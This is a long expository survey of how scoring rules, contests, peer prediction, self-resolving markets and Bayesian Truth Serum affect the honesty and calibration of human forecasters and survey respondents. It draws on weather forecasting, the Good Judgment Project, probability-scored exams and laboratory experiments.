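Calibration doesn't make forecasts informative either. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe how the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided Brier's penalty into parts. For a yes-or-no event, if one counts only the squared error on the event itself, the average penalty is

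c(1 − c) + calibration error − resolution

Here c is the share of days on which it rained. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of days given that probability on which it rained. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and c. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a penalty of 0.25. Another says 80% on five days, four of which are wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which is wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her resolution of 0.09 lowers her penalty to 0.16.

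### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service began attaching probabilities of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, as Murphy and Winkler (1973) recount in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*. Within a few years its forecasters were very well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that from April 1967 to March 1968, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points for the period immediately ahead and five points for forecasts two periods further out. Each figure is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. Most other people do much worse. In various studies, participants gave ranges that should have contained the true value of some quantity 98% of the time, but the value fell outside the range in 20% to 50% of cases.

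Some other groups of forecasters had larger errors, but not of the kind seen in the laboratory. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City, whom Williams studied in 1951, overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this may be a natural form of hedging, since people more readily forgive a forecaster when they carry an umbrella unnecessarily than when they get soaked. In 4,138 forecasts that Root analysed in 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, the opposite of a drift towards 50%.

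Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 members of the National Weather Service, and about half admitted that their impressions of how the public reads forecasts affected what they issued. Some moved their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and others towards the usual frequency of rain for the place and season. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out when researchers pool many forecasters, so the excellent averages of 1967 and 1968 may hide a fair amount of individual misreporting.

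A commercial provider may have further reasons to depart from its best estimate. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but overall The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. It also artificially avoided forecasts of 50% (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*), which no proper scoring rule would reward.

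### What practice and feedback can do alone

A score can both reward honest forecasts and show forecasters their mistakes. None of these weather studies compares forecasters whose scores had consequences with others whose scores had none, so their data can't separate the two effects. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Murphy attributed the good results of 1967 and 1968 to the experience forecasters had gained with probabilities and to the use of data from their real work. Some of the earlier data came from experiments or from events for which forecasters did not normally give probabilities.

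Forecasters could also judge their own uncertainty accurately before Brier's rule existed. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by confidence. Of those he called almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those in which he had normal confidence and 78.7% of those he called doubtful.

Experiments confirm that feedback can greatly improve calibration. In 1958 Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and state their confidence. The 14 people who saw their own calibration curves after each session had cut their calibration error by an average of 48% by the fifth day. Among six others, who saw only a count of the confidence levels they had used, the error rose by 36%. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the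 performance of probability forecasters*, also found that calibration feedback helped. Murphy and Daan in 1984, and Murphy and others in 1985, found the same in field studies of working weather forecasters.

In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, participants who had learned the outcomes of their forecasts kept their improvements after the feedback stopped. This suggests that they had learned something about their own biases, and it is evidence against the idea that feedback works by making people feel watched, which would make it a kind of incentive. However, their forecasts also became noisier, and in one experiment this cancelled out the gain in accuracy from the smaller bias.

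Skills learned this way may not carry over to other questions. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), trained participants improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Professional forecasters had similar trouble with unfamiliar questions. Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five points and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The area forecast should never be lower than any of the point forecasts, but in 7.7% of cases it was lower than the highest one. In Denver, two forecasters gave probabilities that the next day's high temperature would fall within a given interval, and they were overconfident at every probability level they used. Even so, Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from a wider set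 of programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for temperature as well as rain.

### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting political events is harder to practise than forecasting rain, because each question is different and the outcome may not be known for months. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on such questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was one of five university-based teams in the tournament's first two years. It recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts by the Brier rule.

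The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive a short training in probability or no training, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year, it put the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, found that training, teamwork and the elite teams all improved both calibration and resolution. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the gain from about an hour of training at roughly 10%, and the advantage of teams over individuals in the first year at 23%.

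These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, since the Brier rule applied in every condition. Two other experiments within the project come closer. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared forecasters ranked by Brier score with prediction market traders ranked by earnings. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasts, but less accurate than a statistically weighted average of the team forecasts. However, the groups differed in much more than the scoring formula, since traders could see prices and had to find someone to trade with. Chang and colleagues (2017) held some forecasters accountable for their accuracy and others for the quality of their reasoning, and the first group forecast better. This suggests that attaching consequences to a score helps, but it doesn't show that the score has to be proper.

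Volunteers received a gift certificate for taking part, whatever their score. Those who reached the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. They add that forecasters are rarely paid by a proper scoring rule outside the laboratory, and that most real forecasting contests reward only the top-ranked participants.

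### Why prizes for the top rank reward exaggeration

A prize for the best score changes what a forecaster should report, even if the score is proper. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. One forecaster believes the event's probability is 80%, the other believes it is 90%, and the one with the better quadratic score wins the prize.

If both forecasters are honest, the one who says 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by 0.15², or about two cents on a one-dollar scale. That would be a good reason to be honest if she were paid her score, but here she is competing for a prize, and exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning it. Her rival has the same reason to report more than 95%.

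At least one winner has described using this kind of strategy. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five. His account doesn't show how common such tactics are, but such contests tend to favor people who use them well.

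Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, under one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of forecasts exaggerated to win a contest is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Averaging tends to produce overly cautious figures, and exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts already correct for the caution and can make good use of honest reports. They also object that contestants who spend time modelling their rivals have less time to study the question.

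An organizer could avoid the problem by paying each forecaster according to her score, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay out. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking the winner cannot always make honesty strictly best unless it involves chance. A rule without chance can produce only a limited number of results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some changes to her report will make no difference.

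Their solution is a lottery. With scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is

(1 + her score − average score of the others) ÷ number of forecasters

These chances always add up to one, and each depends on the forecaster's own report only through her proper score. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Honesty is now her best choice, but only by about one percentage point, as weak an incentive as in the urn experiment. The lottery also favours the better forecaster only slightly when there is one event. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful scheme for two forecasters and one event does better.

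With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. The proof that honesty is best assumes that learning the outcome of one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. This assumption seems reasonable for unrelated questions, but not for the results of one election in neighbouring districts. The arguments for both lotteries are mathematical, and real contestants may not respond to such small differences in their chances.

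### Examinations scored by probability

Students care about their marks, so exams test scoring rules with real stakes. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes courses in which students assign a probability to each of four answers instead of choosing one, and the logarithmic rule sets their marks. The marks for one question on a 15-question test are as follows.

| Probability given to the correct answer | Marks |
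|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 |
| 70% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | −4.4 |
| 1% | −15.5 |
| 0% | minus infinity |

Bickel prefers this rule partly because students can accept its results. On a question with four answers, the quadratic rule also bases the mark on how a student divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A student can therefore give the correct answer a higher probability than a classmate did and still get a lower mark. Bickel calculated from five years of Stanford tests that this would have happened to about 6% of students on a typical question and to more than 28% on one of them.

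A student who gives 0% to a correct answer must actually drop the course or fail it, as Bickel explains in the first lecture. Some students worried about scoring minus infinity as though it were outside their control, and Bickel replied that they could avoid it by not writing zero. Students may also sign a "safe harbor" statement, which replaces every zero with a small probability of their choice. With a replacement of 0.1%, a student who mistakenly writes zero loses about 27 marks instead of having to drop or fail the course. Bickel tells students who insist that an answer is impossible that people misread questions and swap answers by mistake.

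For homework, Bickel's students plotted the expected mark for every possible report on a two-answer question and saw that it peaked at their true belief. Bickel did not directly test how well they understood the rule. In the laboratory, people reported less accurately when they saw the payments change as they chose, but Bickel's students had weeks of small quizzes to get used to the rule. Bickel says that they were worried at first but overcame their fear with practice, and that some came to enjoy the system.

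The students' probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Bickel analysed 61,800 probabilities from 1,030 students over five semesters and sorted them into 20 ranges. In all but four ranges, the share of correct answers was about what perfect calibration would produce. The four exceptions included the two highest ranges and the range from 0% to 5%, which contained almost 40% of the probabilities. This evidence is less extensive than the total suggests, because each class answered the same 15 questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned that a few deceptive questions can distort the results when many people answer them. On one question in Bickel's data, a class of 166 thought a wrong answer more than twice as likely as the correct one.

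Bickel's data also don't show that calibration improved, because there was no comparable test before the course or in a class with ordinary marking. They can't show that students reported honestly either. Risk aversion would push reports towards an even spread over the answers, while competition for a limited number of A grades would push them towards 0% and 100%. Bickel acknowledges that these two effects could partly cancel out.

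University College London has used a gentler scheme since 1994. Medical students choose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A correct answer earns that number of marks, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. A student with a probability p of being right expects p marks at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 1 is therefore the best choice below 67%, level 2 between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above 80%. *Using certainty-based marking*, Moodle's guide to the version in its teaching software, gives the same thresholds. Students need only judge which of the three ranges their belief falls into, and they can lose at most 6 marks on any question.

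*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 examinations under this scheme, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true-or-false questions. The chapter *Confidence Based Marking* says that the marks measure knowledge more reliably than conventional ones, and that students readily accept the scheme although few teachers use it. More reliable marks are useful to examiners, but they don't show that students became better at judging their own certainty.

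### Selection, experience, reputation and payment

The people in these studies were not a random sample. About a third of the participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. A profession or tournament that keeps its better forecasters could end up with a well-calibrated group even if its scoring rule changed nobody's behaviour. Some of Bickel's students dropped the course after hearing how it would be marked, and Bickel did not learn why. If they were the students most likely to misjudge their own certainty, the remaining class would look better calibrated than the full class would have.

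The effect of experience is just as hard to separate from that of payment, because a forecaster who receives scores for years also sees the outcomes for years. Reputation rewards a forecaster for being right, but it can also give her a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Bickel's students heard repeatedly that honest reports would earn the best marks, and nobody mentioned that they were competing. Some of their honesty may have been an announcement effect, in which people change their answers because they are told that honesty is rewarded, whatever the scoring formula.

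To isolate the effect of a scoring rule, a researcher would have to give forecasters the same questions, training and feedback, and randomly vary only how their scores affect their rewards. Bickel wrote in 2010 that, after more than 40 years of use, no one had carefully studied how people respond to different scoring rules. Later laboratory experiments have filled only part of that gap.

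## Peer prediction and betting games with known signals

Peer prediction, unlike a proper scoring rule, allows more than one equilibrium. Experimenters can find out which one people settle on by handing out the private signals themselves. They give each player a ball or a piece of candy from a known mixture and ask what she received. They can then identify every false report, as in the urn experiment. The instructions also give the players a common prior.

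### The candy game

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled experiment of this kind on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players read a story about children at Halloween. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and nobody knows which. At a type A house 20% of the candies are M&M's, at a type B house 70% are, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which kind it was and pays them according to a table that compares their claims.

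The instructions said a player could claim either candy and the clown had no way of checking. Gao and colleagues avoided words like "lying" because Mechanical Turk workers tend to associate misbehaviour with losing their pay. After an 11-page tutorial, workers had three attempts at a quiz, and 79% of those who tried it passed. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games, most of them 20 rounds long. Players kept the same partners throughout a game and couldn't talk to one another, but after each round the screen showed how many of the others had claimed each candy. Everyone earned $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

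In the simplest version, with three players, the computer compared each player's claim with that of one randomly chosen partner. We call this the unequal rule because it paid more for agreeing on M&M's than for agreeing on gummy bears.

| Player's claim | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who receives M&M's should raise her estimate that the house is type B and put the chance that her partner also has M&M's at 0.59. If her partner is honest, she can expect to earn 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about 92 cents, by telling the truth. Claiming gummy bears would earn her 0.59 × $0.30 + 0.41 × $1.20, or about 67 cents. A player with gummy bears can expect 90 cents from honesty and 57 cents from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 91 cents a round on average.

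But if all three players claim M&M's whatever they receive, each earns $1.50 every round. Claiming gummy bears every time is also an equilibrium and pays $1.20.

A player with gummy bears can expect to earn more by lying if she thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the claim used to set her pay comes from someone who always says M&M's. For example, if one partner always claims M&M's and the other is honest, she expects $1.04 from claiming M&M's and 60 cents from telling the truth.

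A third of the players claimed M&M's in every round, and another third switched to doing so partway through. The share of games in which all three players did this rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. Only about 15% of players were honest throughout, and no more than 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Most of the remaining games had not settled into any pattern. Players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than honest groups would have earned, but their dishonesty meant that the clown learned less and less.

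### Making the empty answers less attractive

Gao and colleagues then tried plain output agreement, an equal rule that paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents for any mismatch. They hoped that players would find it harder to coordinate if neither candy paid better. At first, 32% of players were honest, compared with 16% under the unequal rule. By the end, however, 36% of games had settled on gummy bears, and fewer than 4% were honest.

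Nearly all the players who began honestly and later stopped switched to always claiming gummy bears, probably because 55% of all candies were gummy bears. When everyone is honest, a player with M&M's expects her partner to claim gummy bears 41% of the time. She gains by claiming gummy bears herself once there is more than about a 15% chance that her partner always does so. A player with gummy bears gains by claiming M&M's only if the chance that her partner always claims M&M's is above about 25%. In the exit survey, players said they had chosen gummy bears deliberately after noticing that the others were more likely to have received them.

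When a payment rule compares each player's claim with only one other player's, players can always earn more by all making the same claim than by all being honest. The next two rules therefore used four players and compared each player's claim with the other three.

Under what might be called the dissent rule, a player earned 90 cents for agreeing with none of the other three players, 10 cents for agreeing with one, $1.50 for agreeing with two, and 80 cents for agreeing with all three. If everyone gave the same answer, each player could gain 10 cents by dissenting, so a uniform answer was no longer an equilibrium. Some uninformative patterns remained stable, such as three players always claiming M&M's and the fourth always claiming gummy bears. But these are hard to coordinate on without talking, and fewer than 5% of games reached one.

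The players didn't become honest either. Not one game ended with all four telling the truth. More than half of the players answered almost at random, claiming M&M's 54% of the time when they had them and 42% of the time when they didn't. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been unable to decide what to do with such a complicated table. Another possibility is that they had found an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin, and 11% of games seemed to match it. Confusion seems the better explanation to me of most of this behaviour, 

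because tossing a coin pays only 81 cents a round and honesty would have paid 91. The average was 87 cents, so these players, unlike those under the first two rules, earned less than honest groups would have.

Under the last rule, a penalty rule, uniform answers were still equilibria but paid only 15 cents, while honesty by everyone paid 50 cents on average. When exactly two other players made the same claim, a player earned $1.50 for claiming M&M's and 90 cents for claiming gummy bears. Every other case paid 10 or 15 cents. Over 30 rounds, fewer than 2% of games settled on M&M's and none on gummy bears. Again, no game became honest. By the end, 26% of players were claiming M&M's every time, possibly because that claim offered the largest payment.

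This rule was a poor test of whether people respond to an incentive to be honest, because it gave half of them almost no such incentive. Even if everyone else told the truth, a player with gummy bears would expect 39 cents from honesty and 37 from lying. If one of the other three players always claimed M&M's, she would expect 51 cents from honesty and 59 from lying.

| Payment rule | Games ending honest | Games ending on a uniform answer | Average pay per round | Pay if all were honest |
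|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 5% or fewer | about 46% (M&M's) | $1.13 | $0.91 |
| Equal | under 4% | 36% (gummy bears) | $1.05 | $0.98 |
| Dissent | none | not an equilibrium | $0.87 | $0.91 |
| Penalty | none | under 2% (M&M's) | $0.57 | $0.50 |

For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat payment of 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them reported every candy truthfully, though they had nothing to gain by it. Only 20% of players under the dissent rule and 16% under the penalty rule were honest throughout. Comparing individuals is fairer than counting honest games, because a game counts as honest only if all four players are. If the flat-paid players had been randomly grouped in fours, only about a fifth of the groups would have been honest throughout.

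### How rules of thumb spread without communication

A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy. A player who receives M&M's and says so may be honest or may say M&M's every time. To tell the two apart, Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unobserved from a sequence of observations.

The model assumes that each player follows one of a few strategies in each round. A strategy specifies how often she claims M&M's when she has them and how often she claims them when she has gummy bears. Between rounds she either keeps her strategy or switches, with fixed probabilities. A computer searched from 100,000 random starting points for the strategies and switching probabilities that best explained the recorded claims. A model with four strategies best balanced fit and simplicity.

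Under the unequal rule, the search found these four:

| Strategy | Claims M&M's when holding M&M's | Claims M&M's when holding gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Always M&M's | 100% | 99% |
| Honest | 99% | 4% |
| Nearly always gummy bears | 13% | 9% |
| Mixed | 82% | 45% |

Gao and colleagues had not programmed the computer to look for honesty or uniform answers, but it found both, which suggests that many players were following rules simple enough to state in a few words. Whatever strategy players were using, they had at least a 90% chance of keeping it for the next round.

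Such rules of thumb can settle into a heuristic equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players follow a simple rule, like always giving the same report, instead of working out the best reply. Under the unequal rule, picking the answer with the largest number next to it leads to an uninformative equilibrium, so we can't tell from the claims alone whether a player calculated anything. The penalty rule gives better evidence, because many players chose M&M's every time even though they would all have earned 15 cents if everyone had done the same. But since some of the others kept claiming gummy bears, players earned slightly more on average than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

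Players didn't need to talk because they could infer each other's strategies from their claims. If both partners are honest, they will both claim M&M's in about 26% of rounds. Three such rounds in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so a player who sees them has good reason to think that her partners have stopped reporting truthfully. Her best response is then to claim M&M's too, which makes the pattern even clearer to the others.

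The model can't prove that players switched for this reason, because it treats each player separately and ignores what her partners did, though the exit survey supports the explanation for the equal rule. The overall results don't depend on the model. Gao and colleagues also checked from which round onwards all the claims in a game fitted an equilibrium, and got almost the same results.

### How far the candy results carry

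Lehmann objects that the game made it very easy to exploit the payments, since players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving players new partners in every round, much as Miller and colleagues proposed choosing the reference rater at random. New partners would probably make players settle on the same answer more slowly. But a third of the players under the unequal rule claimed M&M's from the first round, before they had seen anyone else's claim, so the payment table alone was enough to lead them to that answer.

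Lehmann also objects that telling the truth took no effort, which favours the flat payment. A player only had to repeat what was on her screen, whereas a restaurant critic has to eat the meal. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to cases where finding the truth takes effort. This doesn't follow from their results, though. A critic who always says "good" can skip the meal, so the effort also makes uninformative answers more tempting.

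The comparison with the flat payment also changed more than the payment, because flat-paid players were alone and never saw anyone else's claims, while the others played in groups. Some of the dishonesty may therefore have come from playing with other people and not from the payments. The equal and unequal rules give a cleaner comparison, because both used groups of three. The share of players who started out honest was twice as high under the equal rule, so the payments mattered. However, Gao and colleagues ran the versions one after another and designed the later ones in response to the earlier results, which weakens this comparison too.

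The stakes were also low. Since the bonus was an average over 20 rounds, a player with M&M's who lied once to honest partners under the unequal rule lost little more than a cent. According to Lehmann, the instructions explained how the payments worked but not their purpose, whereas someone running a real survey would probably tell respondents that honest answers earn more. The candy game therefore shows how people respond to the payments alone, without an announcement effect.

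### Peer bets when the signal takes work

A simpler way to pay people by comparison with their peers is to let them bet on what others will say. In 2017 Baillon proposed a Bayesian market, in which people trade an asset whose value is the share of respondents who answer yes. As under BTS, the assumption is that people treat their own answers as evidence about others' answers, so those who would say yes should buy and those who would say no should sell. Their trades reveal their answers without anyone having to state a prediction.

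*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) turned this idea into a single question. The organizer announces the share of yes answers people would expect in advance. A respondent who says yes earns the actual share minus the announced share, multiplied by a sum of money, and a respondent who says no earns the negative of that amount. The bet requires respondents to agree on the expected share but not on every detail of a common prior.

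Baillon and colleagues recruited 210 American students online to test whether such bets make people put effort into getting information. In each of ten tasks, a student saw two boxes of 100 balls and had to guess which one a virtual coin toss had selected as the "actual box". She knew how many yellow and blue balls the two boxes held in total, and that the left box held more than half of the yellow ones. Before guessing, she could draw one ball from the actual box, but only after correctly counting the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros.

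All students received a basic payment of £3.25, and one group received nothing more. A second group also made outcome-based bets, winning 20p for each correct guess and losing 20p for each wrong one. The third group made peer bets. For example, if the boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls in total, the announced shares were 60% for the left box and 40% for the right. If 82% of the other students then chose the left box, a student who chose left won 22p and one who chose right lost 22p.

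In this example, a student who thinks every permitted mixture equally likely expects 80 yellow balls in the left box and 40 in the right. A yellow ball raises her probability for the left box from one half to two thirds, so a bet on that box is worth about 7p. A blue ball raises her probability for the right box to three quarters, so a bet on that box is worth 10p. Yellow comes up 60% of the time, and she expects to break even without a draw, so the draw is worth about 8p on average.

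The two kinds of bet are equally valuable in this calculation, but only if the other students also do the counting. If a fifth of them skip it and choose the left box 60% of the time, their guesses pull the overall share back towards the announced one, and the value of a draw under peer betting falls by a fifth. The value of a draw does not change when the outcome settles the bet.

Students with a flat payment did the counting in just over 71% of tasks, compared with 88% for those with peer bets and 94% for those with outcome-based bets. Baillon and colleagues estimated that peer bets raised the rate by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 27, and that outcome-based bets raised it by 23 points. Adjusting for age, sex and similar factors lowered the estimate for peer bets to 14 points and left the one for outcome-based bets unchanged. Peer bets thus produced between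 60% and 70% of the extra effort produced by outcome-based bets, which require an answer key. This is encouraging for questions that have no answer key, although the high rate under flat payment shows that most of these students were willing to count zeros without being paid extra for it.

The experiment provides less evidence about honesty. In all three groups, students who had drawn a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, but Baillon and colleagues note that the students had hardly any reason to choose differently.

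Participants who skipped the counting under peer betting chose the left box about as often as the announced share suggested. This matches an equilibrium in which uninformed people answer at random in those proportions. However, students on a flat payment who skipped the counting did much the same, even though they had no bet to consider. A habit of matching guesses to the proportions on the screen would explain both groups' choices.

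Unlike the candy players, these students did not settle on an empty answer. Coordination was hard because they never saw one another's choices, each pair of boxes appeared only once, and about 70 people took part in each group. The design also cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, so complete agreement earns nothing, but near-complete agreement can still pay well. If 95% of students had chosen the left box at an announced share of 60%, each of those students would have won 35p, several times what an honest draw was worth. People who could see or talk to one another might well discover this.

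The students seem to have understood the peer bets reasonably well. Before the tasks, 57 of the 70 students with peer bets correctly answered a question about their payment, compared with 67 of the 72 whose bets depended on the outcome. By the end, 66 and 72 did. In a survey about Covid rules, peer bets also led more people to admit breaking the guidance. But Lehmann reports that a Bayesian market made no difference to truthful reporting in a study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), *Follow the money, not the majority*. The two designs are so similar that the different results are hard to explain.

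### Markets that settle on their own closing price

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 80p, the implied probability of the event is about 80%. A self-resolving market instead pays traders according to its own closing price, so it can cover questions whose answers nobody will ever learn.

Traders in a self-resolving market may try to guess one another's guesses and lose touch with the question. An informed trader in an ordinary market knows that the outcome will eventually prove her right, but she has no such assurance in a self-resolving one. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, proposed a more hopeful "face value" hypothesis, that traders will treat the question as a real one and expect others to do the same because it is the only thing they can all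 be sure of having in common.

They tested the idea with six traders, who estimated the share of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, three randomly chosen traders used an ordinary market and the other three a self-resolving one. The traders received information about balls drawn from the urn at one-minute intervals. The markets closed at a random moment, so nobody could profit by making a large trade just before the end.

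Closing prices in the self-resolving markets missed the true share by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 13 in the ordinary markets. Without the one round in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%, the two kinds of market were about equally accurate. The experiment shows that self-resolving markets can work, but it had too few traders and rounds to show how often they will.

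In interviews two days later, four of the six traders clearly understood the difference between the markets. One of the four had traded the same way in both because there seemed to be no other basis for trading. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgment given the balls drawn.

A larger experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), also titled *Self-resolving information markets*, again found that the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy. Lehmann points out that very few of its participants passed the comprehension check. If they didn't realise that the closing price would settle their bets, they would have traded as though the urn would settle them. The result would then apply only to people who don't understand the difference between the two markets, and would not be evidence that traders who do understand it will answer the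 question as asked.

Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, compared an ordinary market with three whose payouts did not depend on the outcome. Two paid according to the closing price, with one closing at a fixed time and the other at a random time. The third paid according to the volume-weighted average price over the whole period. According to Lehmann, the experiment had only 78 participants, and all three alternatives did slightly worse than the ordinary market. On yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. The participants may have known too little about the questions for any payment scheme to extract useful answers.

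The traders in the urn markets had an advantage over the candy players because they saw no table showing that a particular price would pay best. With a hundred prices to choose from, they could most easily agree by following the evidence from the urn. A trader with a reason to push the price elsewhere could give the others a different price to agree on. In an ordinary market, other traders can profit by betting against her and waiting for the outcome, but in a self-resolving market they may do better by following her. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams did not test this possibility.

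## Bayesian Truth Serum tested against a known benchmark

In the candy game, the experimenters knew what each player had received because they had handed it out. Researchers can't check answers this way with BTS, which is for questions about people's own opinions, knowledge and habits. They have instead used questions where some answers must be false, or where they know roughly what honest answers should add up to. They have asked people whether they recognise made-up names, had them report coin tosses, and compared votes that cost nothing with votes that cost money.

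BTS reduced false answers in most of these experiments, sometimes substantially. But in nearly all the experiments, participants were told that honest answers would earn more and weren't shown how the scores worked. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the announcement rather than the formula.

### Claims to recognise invented names

Weaver and Prelec used a questionnaire that lists names and terms and asks which ones the respondent recognises. One third of the items were foils, or made-up names. People who like to appear knowledgeable tend to claim to recognise some of these. Weaver and Prelec did not warn respondents about the foils and counted every claim to recognise one as untruthful, whether it came from deceit or carelessness.

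In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognised each of 72 items and predicted how many others would. The BTS group heard that an MIT professor had recently invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that the top-scoring third of participants would get $25 each. In the control group, the instructions simply asked for honest answers, and a random third got $25 each. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

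Controls claimed to recognise 20% of the foils, or 42% when they were paid 10 cents per claim. Respondents under BTS claimed to recognise 14%, with or without the payment. They also spent about a minute longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement probably came from greater care.

The second experiment, with 117 students from an online panel, tied pay more closely to the formula. People in the BTS groups earned $1.50 for each point of their information score, and after every item the screen showed how much each answer paid. Controls earned a flat 25 cents per item. The payment for exaggerating was now 25 cents per claim.

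| Payment | Real items recognised | Foils "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 58% | 24% |
| Flat payment plus 25 cents a claim | 77% | 55% |
| BTS | 54% | 13% |
| BTS plus 25 cents a claim | 56% | 16% |

BTS cut false claims by nearly half among people with no financial reason to exaggerate, and by more than two thirds among people who had one. Respondents under BTS were also better at telling real items from foils. The gap between the rates at which they claimed the two was 41 percentage points, compared with 34 under the flat payment. The drop in false claims therefore didn't come only from saying "no" more often, although respondents under BTS did claim slightly fewer real items.

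Some false claims were honest mistakes. More than half of the people under BTS said they recognised "interjunction", which looks like "interjection", and 43% said they recognised a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. BTS barely changed these figures, as expected if people sincerely believed they knew the items. Other claims were probably true but counted as false. Weaver and Prelec treated "capacitance" as an invented word, but it is an ordinary term in electronics, and some of the people who claimed to know it probably did. BTS reduced claims to recognise it by 27 percentage points, one of its largest reductions.

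### A signed oath and votes to donate

Jacquemet and colleagues found in 2009 that people who signed a solemn oath gave more truthful answers about what they would pay for things. Weaver and Prelec compared such an oath with BTS in a laboratory experiment with 70 people, all of whom earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the foils, compared with 21% under BTS.

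Every group in this experiment had either the oath or BTS. But people in the second experiment who were paid to exaggerate, and who had signed nothing, claimed 55% of the foils when each claim earned them 25 cents. The oath thus seems to have done very little against a smaller temptation. A general appeal to honour is evidently weaker than BTS as Weaver and Prelec ran it, where people were promised that honesty pays and shown the payments after each item.

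Weaver and Prelec's last experiment addressed a familiar problem in valuing public goods, which is that people say they would give money more readily than they give it. They had 114 people vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. In one group the majority's decision was binding on everyone, and 44% voted to donate. When the vote was hypothetical, 76% did. Among people who cast a hypothetical vote under BTS, 47% voted to donate, as did 50% of others who had first practised with BTS on the recognition questionnaire.

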